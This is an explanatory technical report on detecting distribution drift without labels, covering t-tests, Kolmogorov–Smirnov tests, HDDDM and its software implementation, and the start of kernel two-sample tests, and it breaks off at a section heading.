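# Detecting distribution drift without labels: t-tests, Hellinger distance (HDDDM), kernel two-sample tests, and the drift they miss

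## What a drift detector without labels can and cannot be asked

Drift is a change over time in the probability distribution that produces a stream of data. It can happen because a sensor ages, a shop's customers change their habits, or a bank relaxes its lending rules. Drift matters most when someone still relies on a predictive model fitted to data from before the change. A drift detector compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm when the two seem to come from different distributions.

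The direct way to check whether a model has deteriorated is to compare its predictions with the true outcomes, or labels, but these often arrive too late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, where a lender has to wait to see whether the borrower repays. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates how such delays affect an alarm on falling precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct). The alarm fires soon after the decline begins if labels arrive at once, and several steps late if they take a week. If they take months or years, as mental-health outcomes do, it never fires within the simulated period. Detectors that need no labels avoid this delay, but in the same simulation no label-free monitor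 gave a reliable signal when precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

### Two windows and one question

Most detectors compare two batches of data: a reference window of older data, perhaps from a period when the model performed well, and a current window of recent data. The detector runs a two-sample test of whether both batches could have come from the same distribution. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) state the hypotheses in their usual form in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, a study of drift detection at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. The null hypothesis is P_R = P_C and the alternative is P_R ≠ P_C, where P_R is the distribution behind the reference window and P_C is the one behind the current window.

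A two-sample test boils both windows down to one number, the statistic, which measures how different they look. Two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the statistic will rarely be zero even without drift. The p-value takes care of this. It is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. The user picks a level in advance, commonly 0.05, and the detector raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. (A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the chance of drift is 97%.)

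A drift detector can be judged by its false alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when there is no drift, and its power, the probability of an alarm when there is drift. If the p-values are valid, the chosen significance level caps the false alarm rate, although at 5% per comparison a detector that runs every hour still raises about one false alarm a day when there is no drift. Power has no guaranteed minimum, because it depends on the size of the drift, the amount of data and how sensitive the statistic is to that kind of change. In their survey *One or two things we know about concept drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) note that 100 samples are enough for some streams while 10,000 are too few for others. They regard this as a feature of all statistical tests, and they advise controlling false alarms first and accepting that some mild drifts will go unnoticed.

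### One feature at a time, or all together

When detectors miss drift, it is often because they look at each feature separately instead of looking at the features together. Suppose a machine reports temperature and pressure, and each window contains four equally likely readings.

| Reading | Temperature, both windows | Pressure, reference window | Pressure, current window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
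| 2 | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 3 | 1 |

In both windows, temperature is 20 half the time and 24 half the time, and pressure is 1 half the time and 3 half the time. Each feature's marginal, which is its distribution taken alone, is therefore the same in both windows. So are its mean (22 for temperature, 2 for pressure) and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean (4 for temperature, 1 for pressure). Someone watching one chart per feature would see no change.

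The joint distribution, which is the distribution of the pairs, has changed. In the reference window, low temperature always comes with low pressure, and high temperature with high pressure. In the current window, all four combinations occur equally often. The covariance, which is the average product of the two features' deviations from their means, falls from 2 to 0. Means, variances and covariances are all moments, which are averages of powers or products of features. Covariance detects this drift, but the dependence between features can also change without changing any covariance.

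### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

So far the data have consisted only of inputs. Let X be all the features together and Y the label a model has to predict. Their joint distribution is P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), and either factor can change. If a lender starts to attract younger applicants, P(X) changes. This is input drift, and it may not harm the model. If applicants with the same income and debts default more often in a recession, P(Y|X) changes, and a model that used to be right about those applicants becomes wrong about them.

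Researchers usually call a change in P(X) virtual drift and a change in P(Y|X) real drift. Some reserve "concept drift" for real drift, while others use it for any change. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) restricts virtual drift to cases where P(Y|X) stays fixed. It also writes out Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X), which shows that P(Y|X) can change when the class proportions, P(Y), or the distribution of features within a class, P(X|Y), change.

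No method that receives only X can detect a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) alone. The proof takes three lines:

1. Such a method computes its statistic from the inputs in the two windows and from nothing else.
2. The distribution of those inputs therefore fixes the distribution of the statistic.
3. If P(X) has not changed, the statistic behaves exactly as it would without drift, so the power equals the false alarm rate.

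Solozobov gives much the same argument. It applies to any method, so a neural network or a committee of twenty monitors does no better than a t-test. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, Sanderink (2026) proves a version for scores that a fixed function computes from each input. The proof uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For any detector, power can exceed the false alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the data it receives with and without drift, so the detector can do no better than chance when that distance is zero.

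Sanderink specifies that drift is impossible to detect from the inputs alone only if their joint distribution is unchanged. Even when the marginals are unchanged, the dependence between features may have changed, which is detectable. For example, a method that receives only X can find the drift in the temperature and pressure readings if it tests the readings as pairs.

Sanderink and Solozobov also tested this experimentally. Sanderink pooled a score over 10,000 images and measured how well it distinguished shifted batches from unshifted ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.955 for corrupted images and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. Solozobov took 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, flipped up to 25% of the default labels in a year, and found that no label-free metric changed at all. Metrics that don't use labels can't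 respond to a change in labels alone, so these two null results mostly confirm that no labels had leaked into the code.

In two runs on the same loan data, Solozobov added identical noise to three borrower features, and in the second run also flipped up to 20% of the labels. The monitors gave identical readings in both. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixtures, where P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, among the drifts that a label-free method can detect. That is correct, but the alarm comes entirely from the change in P(X), and its size does not indicate how many labels have changed.

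Monitoring the model's predictions has the same limit. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes detectors meant to catch real drift by monitoring the classifier's output in place of the true label. But the output of a fixed model is a function of X, so the first line of the proof still applies. Three of the four monitors in the Lending Club test tracked the model's scores or its confidence, and they changed as little as the one that tracked the features. Predictions can reveal a change in P(Y|X) only if the inputs also shift or someone has retrained the model on new labels.

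### What "unsupervised" can mean

Papers use "unsupervised" in different senses. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) uses it for detectors that receive only X. Hinder and colleagues call a task unsupervised if it concerns a joint or marginal distribution rather than the conditional one, and the longer 2023 version of their survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, warns that others use the word for online learning with few or no labels. A detector called unsupervised may receive X alone, X class by class, or a stacked vector (X,Y) in which the label is one more column.

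A detector that pools data from all classes can miss drift within individual classes. Ditzler and Polikar (2011), in *Hellinger Distance Based Drift Detection for Nonstationary Environments*, introduced HDDDM, which compares histograms of each feature. Surveys list it among the unsupervised detectors, but its stated assumptions include labelled batches. To motivate the method, they simulated two classes whose centres move around a circle. After 100 steps the points are back where they started, with the labels exchanged. The distance computed on all the data therefore returned to its minimum every 100 steps, while the distances computed within each class returned to theirs every 200.

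In its discussion of unsupervised detection, *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (Hinder, Artelt and Hammer, 2019) gives an example in which two classes lie on the two diagonals of a symmetric cross and then swap places. Within each class, the means, variances and marginals stay the same, and only the direction of the dependence between the features flips. The cross as a whole does not change, so the drift is purely in P(Y|X), and a detector needs the class labels to detect it.

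Pullu and colleagues run their tests on stacked vectors, which combine X with a label column. They call the tests unsupervised because the tests need no labelled evaluation feedback, but they state that the tests do not run on X alone. What the tests can detect therefore depends on which label the column contains. It was the true class in their public test streams and an artificial label, built for the purpose, in their company data. In deployment, they write, it would be the label that the model emits. For a fixed model, that label adds no information to X.

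| What the detector receives | True labels needed | Can it detect a change in how labels depend on inputs while P(X) stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | No | No |
| X class by class | Yes, in both windows | Usually; not if only the class proportions change |
| (X,Y), Y the true label | Yes, in both windows | Yes |
| (X,Y), Y a fixed model's prediction | No | No |

The "yes" entries mean that the information is there. Whether a particular statistic picks it up is another matter.

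### Blind spots and low power

A detector can miss a drift for two different reasons. One is a blind spot, where the distributions differ but the detector's statistic is zero for them even with unlimited data. The drift in the table above is in the blind spot of a test that compares the means and variances of temperature and pressure. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives a general definition for detectors that reduce each example to a score and use only the scores. The blind spot around a distribution contains every other distribution that produces the same distribution of scores. It can be large. When Hallberg Szabadváry replaced images of handwritten digits with images of letters, chosen so that a classifier's confidence scores matched, the detector did not detect the change.

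The other explanation is low power. With unlimited data, the statistic would settle at some value above zero, but in the available sample that value is too small to distinguish from sampling variation. Pullu and colleagues give an example from a rerun of *Failing Loudly*, a benchmark built on standard image sets. They added random noise to varying proportions of the images and tested each pixel with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature's distribution across two samples. When every image had noise, 50 images were enough to bring the median p-value below 0.05, but when only a tenth had noise, it took 10,000 images.

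Large samples do not solve the problem. Pullu and colleagues used a fast version of a kernel test to compare batches of about 2.75 million rows from the Trendyol data with 100,000 reference rows. When the injected drift flipped between 5% and 10% of the labels over a whole scenario, the test flagged 80.4% of the drifted batches and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the others. When the drift flipped less than 0.6% of the labels, the test could not reliably distinguish drifted batches from the rest. They do not establish how much of that failure was due to the test itself and how much to the alarm threshold they had set.

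In their public streams, which show the other failure, P(X) stays fixed by design and only P(Y|X) changes. Kernel and random-projection tests on the stacked vector detected the drift in all five families of streams. Four common one-column measures missed it in four families and detected it in the fifth only because the program that generated the data had accidentally rescaled the class column. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, run on each column of the stacked vector, detected no drift in two families. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to two causes, which may both have contributed. The test cannot detect a change that affects only the dependence between columns, and testing many columns requires a stricter threshold, which lowers the test's power.

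The remedy for missed drift depends on whether the cause is low power or a blind spot. More data, or a statistic better suited to the expected change, can raise power. A blind spot requires a different statistic, but if the detector receives only X and P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays fixed, detecting the drift requires some labels.

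## Comparing one feature at a time: t-tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and HDDDM

The simplest detectors compare one feature at a time. Each comparison needs only two columns of numbers, and an alarm shows which feature caused it. Welch's t-test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test work directly on the readings in the two windows. HDDDM turns each feature into histograms, averages the differences between the two windows over all features, and looks for jumps in that average.

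### Two tests for a single feature

Welch's t-test checks whether a feature has the same mean in both windows. Suppose the reference window holds M readings with mean x̄_R and variance s_R², and the current window holds N readings with mean x̄_C and variance s_C². The statistic is

t = (x̄_C − x̄_R) / √(s_R²/M + s_C²/N)

The numerator is the gap between the two means. The denominator, called the standard error, is the typical size of that gap when there is no drift. With a few hundred readings per window, a t above 1.96 or below −1.96 gives a p-value under 0.05. The older Student's t-test assumes that both windows have the same variance. Welch's version does not, which suits drift detection because the variance may have changed too.

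The temperature of the machine from the previous section averages 22 in the reference window, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 2. If the current window averages 22.3 with the same standard deviation, and each window has 400 readings, the standard error of the difference is 0.141 and t is 2.12. The p-value is about 0.034, so the test raises an alarm at the 5% level.

Now suppose the temperature starts to swing between 18 and 26, where it used to swing between 20 and 24. The mean is still 22. The standard deviation has doubled, but the variances appear only in the denominator of t, so t stays around zero however many readings come in, as it does for any change that leaves the mean the same.

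The KS test compares the whole marginal. Let F_R(x) be the share of reference readings at or below x, and F_C(x) the same share in the current window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_R(x) − F_C(x)|

In the swinging example, half the current readings are at 18, where the reference window has none, so D is 0.5. With unlimited data, D is zero only if the two marginals are identical. The test raises an alarm when D exceeds c(α) · √((M + N)/(M · N)), where c is about 1.36 at the 5% level. With 400 readings per window the threshold is 0.096, and with 4,000 it is 0.030.

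For continuous features, this threshold is valid whatever the shape of the distribution. For features with only a few distinct values, such as these temperatures, the test raises fewer false alarms than the nominal 5% and loses some power. The KS test is also less powerful than the t-test when a bell-shaped feature shifts without changing shape. The shift of 0.3 degrees that gave a t of 2.12 produces a gap of only 0.06 between the two curves, so the KS test would miss it unless sampling variation widened the gap.

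### Many features and the Bonferroni correction

Each separate feature test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent features, each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 features it is over 99%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by the number of features, d, and raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/d. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The overall false alarm rate is therefore at most d · (α/d) = α, even if the features are correlated.

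The correction reduces each test's power. With 100 features, each test runs at a level of 0.0005, and the KS threshold for windows of 400 readings rises from 0.096 to 0.144. Lowering the threshold to 0.096 again takes about 900 readings per window. If the features are strongly correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary, because the 100 tests largely repeat one another.

The loss matters less when drift affects many features at once, since a single small p-value is enough for an alarm. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* ran the corrected KS test on 100 features with 87,900 current rows. The test detected every drift in which all the means moved by 1% of a standard deviation, but missed nearly all changes in covariance. A shift of 1% of a standard deviation rarely matters in practice, so with samples this large a significant p-value is of little help in deciding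 whether to act.

### HDDDM step by step

Ditzler and Polikar designed HDDDM for data that arrive in batches. The first batch becomes the reference. For each later batch t, the method goes through six steps.

1. For each feature, divide the range into b = √N bins of equal width, rounded down, where N is the number of points in the new batch. Count the points of the new batch and of the reference in each bin. A batch of 400 points gets 20 bins.
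2. Convert the counts into shares, p_i for the new batch and q_i for the reference, and compute the feature's Hellinger distance, H = √( Σ (√p_i − √q_i)² ), where the sum runs over the bins.
3. Average H over the d features. Call the result δ(t).
4. Subtract the previous batch's average: ε(t) = δ(t) − δ(t−1).
5. Compute a threshold β(t) from the sizes of the past changes, |ε|, since the last alarm.
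6. If |ε(t)| > β(t), raise an alarm, discard the reference and make the new batch the reference. Otherwise merge the new batch into the reference by adding its counts to the reference histograms.

The square-root rule for the number of bins is a rule of thumb, and Ditzler and Polikar let users change it if they know more about their data. The method needs little memory because it can discard the data and keep only the reference histograms, the previous distance and the past changes.

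The Hellinger distance between two histograms is zero if they match and reaches its maximum, √2, if no bin contains points from both batches. Some authors divide by √2 so that the maximum is 1, and a threshold on the distance itself must use the same scale. Ditzler and Polikar preferred the Hellinger distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it is bounded and symmetric (swapping the two batches does not change it).

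The square roots in the Hellinger distance give extra weight to bins that are nearly empty in one of the batches. Suppose the reference has a quarter of its points in each of four bins, and the new batch has shares of 0.49, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. The square roots are 0.5 in every bin for the reference and 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 for the new batch. The squared differences are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0.16, so H = √0.20, or about 0.447. The last bin contributes four times as much to the sum as the first, although both shares changed by 0.24.

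HDDDM then averages the distances across features, which dilutes the change. If this feature is the only one of ten to have drifted, it adds 0.045 to δ, a tenth of its own distance. A Bonferroni-corrected test on each feature would use a stricter threshold to account for the other nine, but it would not shrink the signal.

HDDDM works feature by feature because a joint histogram is rarely practical. Ten features with 20 bins each have about ten trillion joint cells, and 400 points leave almost all of them empty. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a survey, warns that histogram estimates become sparse and unstable in high dimensions. It recommends the Hellinger distance for data with few features, or after dimensionality reduction. Using marginals lets HDDDM avoid empty cells but loses all information about dependence between features, so the drift in the temperature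 and pressure table leaves both feature distances at zero.

### Two thresholds and a worked example

Let m be the mean size of the past changes, s their standard deviation and k their number. Ditzler and Polikar offer two thresholds:

- β = m + γ · s, where the user chooses γ, the number of standard deviations;
- β = m + t_{α/2} · s/√k, where t_{α/2} is a quantile of the t distribution at a level α that the user chooses.

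Suppose the past changes have sizes 0.010, 0.020, 0.015 and 0.011. Their mean is 0.014. The squared deviations average 0.0000155, so s is 0.0039. The change for the new batch is 0.020.

| Threshold rule | β | Does a change of 0.020 raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation (γ = 1) | 0.0179 | Yes |
| Two standard deviations (γ = 2) | 0.0219 | No |
| t quantile at α = 0.05, many degrees of freedom | 0.0179 | Yes |
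| t quantile at α = 0.05, three degrees of freedom | 0.0203 | No |

The last two rows differ only in the degrees of freedom. A small sample has fewer degrees of freedom, which raises the t distribution's threshold. Four past changes usually give three degrees of freedom. An implementation that counts the rows of data instead gets hundreds, which lowers the threshold enough to trigger an alarm.

HDDDM compares the features entirely by their histograms. The t quantile only sets the second threshold, which applies to changes in distance, but it has caused some confusion. Hinder and colleagues, for instance, built a variant in which a kernel test replaces "the Hellinger-distance and the t-test", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that HDDDM runs t-tests on the features.

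This difference affects which kinds of drift the method can detect. When the temperature swings between 18 and 26, the t-statistic for the feature has an expected value of zero, but the Hellinger distance is √2, its maximum, because the old and new readings share no bins. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* also applies a t-test to distances. It splits the training, reference and current data into batches, measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a current batch, and runs a paired t-test on the differences between those two distances. There too, the kinds of drift the method can detect depend on the distance, and the t-test only checks whether the distances have changed.

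### Why the t-based threshold tightens

In the second threshold, s/√k is the standard error of the mean change. It measures how precisely the past batches estimate the average, so it shrinks as k grows, even though the spread of individual changes does not. With m and s as in the example and a quantile of 1.96, the threshold is 0.0179 after four changes, 0.0155 after 25 and 0.0148 after 100. By then almost any above-average change raises an alarm.

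A threshold for one new change should allow for both the spread of single changes and the uncertainty about the mean. The textbook formula multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/k). With three degrees of freedom, it gives 0.030 in the example, well above all four thresholds in the table. Even this figure is rough, because the sizes of changes are not normally distributed and successive changes share a distance.

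To estimate how often the rules would raise false alarms, suppose that there is no drift and the changes in distance vary normally around zero. In units of their standard deviation, the sizes of the changes then have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. Once the detector has seen enough batches to estimate these two numbers accurately, about 16% of batches exceed the threshold with γ = 1, and about 4.5% exceed it with γ = 2. The t-based threshold approaches the mean itself, which 42% of changes exceed, so α, like γ, is not a false alarm rate, even though it looks like one. The threshold seldom gets that close to the mean, because every alarm resets the count k to zero.

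### The noise floor

Like other two-sample statistics, the Hellinger distance is above zero even without drift. In Ditzler and Polikar's simulation with static data, it stayed between 0.06 and 0.16.

The size of this noise floor follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a bin has a true share p.

1. In a batch of N points, the observed share has variance p(1 − p)/N.
2. Taking the square root divides that variance by about 4p, provided the bin is well filled. This leaves (1 − p)/(4N).
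3. The reference, with M points, adds (1 − p)/(4M).
4. The true shares add up to 1, so summing over b bins gives an expected squared distance of (b − 1)/4 · (1/M + 1/N).

With 20 bins and 400 points in each window, the squared distance is about 19/4 · 2/400 = 0.024, so the distance is about 0.15. When the reference has grown to 4,000 points, the distance falls to about 0.11. It cannot fall much further, because the new batch still has only 400 points. Averaging over more features makes δ fluctuate less around this floor but does not lower it, because every feature has one.

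Larger batches lower the floor slowly because the number of bins grows with the batch. Halving the floor takes about 16 times as much data. With 10,000 points in each window and 100 bins, it is still 0.07.

A distance of 0.15 is therefore no evidence of drift in one setting and strong evidence in another, which is a good reason to look at changes in the distance. But the changes are also noisy, because with four independent features and batches of 400 points, sampling variation alone moves δ by roughly 0.01 from one batch to the next. The four past changes in the worked example could easily come from data without drift.

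Merging also lowers the floor, from 0.154 with 400 reference points to 0.134 with 800 and 0.126 with 1,200. HDDDM uses only the size of each change, so these early drops count as past changes and raise the threshold for a while.

### Drift that does not arrive as a jump

HDDDM can miss slow drift because its alarm depends on the change in distance from one batch to the next. If drift adds 0.005 to the distance with every batch, the distance rises from 0.11 to 0.21 after 20 batches, nearly double the noise floor, but no single step stands out from random changes of 0.01 or more. The small steps also enter the mean and standard deviation that set the threshold.

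Merging weakens the signal further. If a feature's mean rises by the same amount with each batch, the mean of the merged reference rises half as fast, so the gap between each new batch and the reference grows only half as fast as it would if the reference were fixed.

*Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (2021) used a modified HDDDM as a baseline for its own detector. The modified version applies the threshold to the distance itself, and sets that threshold at the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in an initial stretch of data. It can respond to slow drift, because the distance keeps rising even when no step is large. The threshold depends on the noise floor, so anyone who changes the window size or the number of bins has to recompute it. The modification was probably unavoidable in that study, because the window slid forward one sample at a time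 and successive distances were almost identical.

A different problem arises when a logging error corrupts a single batch and HDDDM correctly raises an alarm. The corrupted batch becomes the new reference. The next batch is normal again and lies far from this reference, but the published method cannot raise an alarm before the third batch after a reset, and meanwhile it merges the normal batches into the reference. If all batches are equally large and the corrupted values share no bins with the normal ones, the distance drops from 1.41 to about 0.77 with the second normal batch and to about 0.61 with the third. The first drop comes too early to raise an alarm, but it increases the threshold enough that the smaller second drop does not exceed it. HDDDM can therefore miss the return to normal and keep the corrupted data in the reference.

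### The rotating checkerboard

Ditzler and Polikar tested HDDDM on seven data sets. They knew exactly when drift occurred in only one of them, a rotating checkerboard, where a point's class depends on whether it falls on a light or a dark square. The board turned by 0.449 radians, about 26 degrees, roughly every 20 steps, giving 15 concepts, or positions of the board, over 300 steps. The results are averages over 10 trials.

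The points always cover the same area, so P(X) never changes and only the labels do. HDDDM could detect these drifts because Ditzler and Polikar used the labels to run it on each class separately. In the table below, sensitivity is the share of real drifts that HDDDM detected, and specificity is the share of steps without drift on which it raised no alarm.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.0 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2.0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
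|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, first class | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity, second class | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Specificity, first class | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Specificity, second class | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| "Performance", both classes pooled | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

With γ = 1, HDDDM found nearly all the drifts in each class. Its specificity was 0.98, which over some 285 steps without drift means about six false alarms per run, compared with about 14 correct ones. Ditzler and Polikar raise an alarm for the whole stream if HDDDM detects drift in either class. This catches drifts that HDDDM misses in one class, such as one at step 102 with γ = 1.5, but it also combines the false alarms from both classes.

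The "performance" figures in the last row, 81% to 92%, measure HDDDM's specificity on pooled data without labels. They are not detection rates, because the pooled data do not drift, and Ditzler and Polikar themselves call them "de facto specificity". Without labels, HDDDM therefore raised a false alarm on 8% to 19% of steps. With γ = 1 the rate was 13%, not far from the 16% in the simple model above.

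Ditzler and Polikar do not explain why there were so many more false alarms on the pooled data than within the classes. One possible reason is that their formula starts the list of past changes at the batch that raised the last alarm, so the list includes the jump that caused it. Within a class, large real jumps would then keep the threshold high for many steps, which would explain why false alarms were rare there and why HDDDM missed about 40% of drifts with γ = 2. The pooled data have no real jumps, so their threshold would stay lower.

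On the other six data sets, and on a second checkerboard that turned continuously, Ditzler and Polikar could not count correct and false alarms. Instead, they compared two copies of a simple classifier, naive Bayes, one that kept learning from all the data and one that started afresh after each alarm. The second usually made fewer errors. This shows that resets help when data keep changing, but not that the alarms were well timed, because the experiment had no control that reset the classifier equally often at random times. This comparison is their only evidence on gradual drift.

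Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, object that HDDDM and similar methods respond to a change in any feature, even one the classifier doesn't rely on. They call alarms about such features false. In this report's terms the alarms are correct, since the inputs did drift, but the drift is harmless and someone may pay for labels just to find that out. Sethi and Kantardzic also note that a change confined to a rare class barely alters the pooled distribution, so HDDDM can miss it even if that class is the one that matters.

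### How current software changes the method

Menelaus, an open-source Python library of drift detectors, includes a version of HDDDM that differs from the published method in several ways. The detector accepts labels but ignores them, so a user who wants the class-by-class version has to split the data by class and run one detector on each part.

Menelaus sets the number of bins to the square root of the size of the merged reference, whereas Ditzler and Polikar use the square root of the size of the new batch. As a result, the noise floor in Menelaus rises as the reference grows, instead of falling as it does under the published rule. With batches of 400 points and a reference that has grown to 4,000, the published rule uses 20 bins and the floor is 0.11, while Menelaus uses 63 bins and the floor is about 0.21.

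Menelaus spaces the bins evenly between the smallest and largest values in the two windows, so a single outlier can hide drift. Suppose the temperature sensor reports 500 degrees once. The 20 bins now stretch from 18 to 500, and each is 24 degrees wide. All the normal readings fall into the first bin, so a change from 20 and 24 degrees to 18 and 26 goes undetected. Because the outlier stays in the merged reference, the feature is useless for detecting drift until the next alarm. Clipping values to a plausible range before they reach the detector prevents this.

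The threshold differs too:

- Menelaus takes the degrees of freedom for the t quantile from the number of rows in the two windows. In the worked example this gives the lower of the two t-based thresholds in the table.
- It starts a fresh list of changes after each alarm but keeps the published divisor, so it divides their sum by one more than their number. With the four changes above, the threshold for γ = 1 comes out at 0.0155, where the ordinary mean and standard deviation give 0.0179.
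- The parameter `significance` is 0.05 by default and has two meanings. With the t-based threshold it is α. If the user switches to the other threshold without changing it, it becomes γ, and the detector raises an alarm at 0.05 standard deviations above the mean.

The published method can first raise an alarm on the third batch after the reference. The first batch gives a distance from the reference, the second gives a change in that distance, and the third gives a change to compare with the earlier one. By default, the Menelaus implementation can raise an alarm on the first batch. It splits the reference in half to get an initial distance, then draws five random subsets of the reference and measures how much the distances between them vary.

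This first threshold is very high. The code sums the differences between all 45 pairs of distances but divides by 5, the number of subsets, so the result is nine times the average difference. The code also sums the distances across features, while the rest of the method averages them, so the threshold rises further with more features. Drift in the first batch after a reset therefore has to be large to cause an alarm, and a user who cares about detecting it should check the threshold on data without drift.

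Menelaus usefully extends HDDDM by recording each feature's distance and how much it changed. When it raises an alarm, it reports the feature whose distance rose most, which HDDDM's averaging would otherwise hide. That feature is a place to start looking, though others may have drifted too.

### Replacing the Hellinger distance

The rest of HDDDM works with any distance between histograms. Helfstein and Braghetto, in *An Empirical Analysis of Data Drift Detection Techniques in Machine Learning Systems* (2024), replaced the Hellinger distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the two histograms, takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each from that average, and averages the results. Like the Hellinger distance, it is symmetric and bounded.

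The same researchers tested the variant further in a journal article, *Evaluating Data Drift Detection and Its Effects on Machine Learning System Performance* (Rocha and Braghetto, 2026). They generated streams of 80,000 rows and five features, with drift in 20,000 of the rows. The drift was abrupt or incremental, and it either affected features in parallel or switched from one feature to another. Both detectors used γ = 1. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that fell on batches with drift, and recall is the share of batches with drift that raised an alarm.

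| Drift | Batch size | Hellinger: precision / recall | Jensen–Shannon: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, abrupt | 1,000 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| Parallel, abrupt | 2,500 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Parallel, incremental | 1,000 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| Parallel, incremental | 2,500 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| Switching, abrupt | 1,000 | 0.69 / 0.42 | 0.69 / 0.42 |
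| Switching, abrupt | 2,500 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 0.29 |
| Switching, incremental | 1,000 | 0.59 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.35 |
| Switching, incremental | 2,500 | 0.60 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.43 |

The scores are identical in seven of the eight settings, and the Hellinger distance does slightly better in the eighth. Rocha and Braghetto conclude that the substitution brought no improvement. A likely reason is that, for small differences between histograms, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is approximately half the squared Hellinger distance, so the two measures rank most pairs of histograms in the same order. Even in the four-bin example, where the difference is large, the divergence is 0.089 and half the squared distance is 0.100.

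The low recall is partly due to the article's definition of a miss, which is any batch with drift that raises no alarm. After an alarm, the drifted batch becomes the reference, so later batches with the same drift match it. A change detector can be right to raise no alarm for those batches, but they still count as misses.

Rocha and Braghetto also reset a naive Bayes classifier after each alarm, on these streams and 16 other data sets. On average, the classifier predicted better with resets from any of the detectors than with no resets. This improvement is little evidence that the alarms were accurate. In one of those data sets, the inputs stay the same while the rule for the labels changes, and the detectors raised alarms throughout the stream, not specifically at the points where the rule changed.

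Anyone reimplementing these methods should be careful with two formulas in the article. The HDDDM formula omits the square roots around the shares, so it computes an ordinary Euclidean distance between histograms instead of the Hellinger distance. The formula for the KS test on many features compares the smallest KS statistic with the Bonferroni threshold. As written, it would raise an alarm only if every feature had drifted. The Bonferroni correction requires the largest statistic, which has the smallest p-value when sample sizes are equal.

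## Running a kernel two-sample test

Unlike HDDDM and the per-feature tests, a kernel two-sample test can detect changes in the dependence between features, and it needs no histograms. It scores the similarity of pairs of readings across all features, then compares the average similarity within each window with the average between windows. These averages differ only by sampling variation unless the distribution has drifted, in which case readings are more similar overall to those in their own window than to those in the other.

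### From similarity scores to a distance

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two readings. For numerical data the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

Here ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the readings, and the bandwidth σ sets how close two readings must be to count as similar. The score is 1 for identical readings, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ.

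Every kernel is also an inner product, k(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y), where φ turns a reading into a list of numbers (an infinitely long one for the Gaussian kernel). The average of φ(x) over a distribution P is the mean embedding of P, written μ_P. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is the distance between the mean embeddings of two distributions. In the standard account, *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) multiply out the square and get

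MMD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent readings from P, y and y′ are independent readings from Q, and E stands for the average. The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the third is the similarity between them. Only k appears, so nobody has to compute φ. The name comes from an equivalent definition: the MMD is the largest gap between the averages of f(x) and f(y) that any function f from a restricted class of smooth functions can produce.

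Replacing each expectation E in the squared MMD with an average over pairs of readings gives an estimate from two windows. The unbiased estimator leaves out pairs of a reading with itself, for which the Gaussian kernel always equals 1. With M and N readings in the windows, including these self-pairs would add (1/M + 1/N) · (1 − E k(x, x′)) to the expected result when there is no drift. This added term is the same kind of noise floor as in HDDDM. Without self-pairs, the estimate averages zero when there is no drift, so it is often slightly negative.

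### The kernel decides what the test compares

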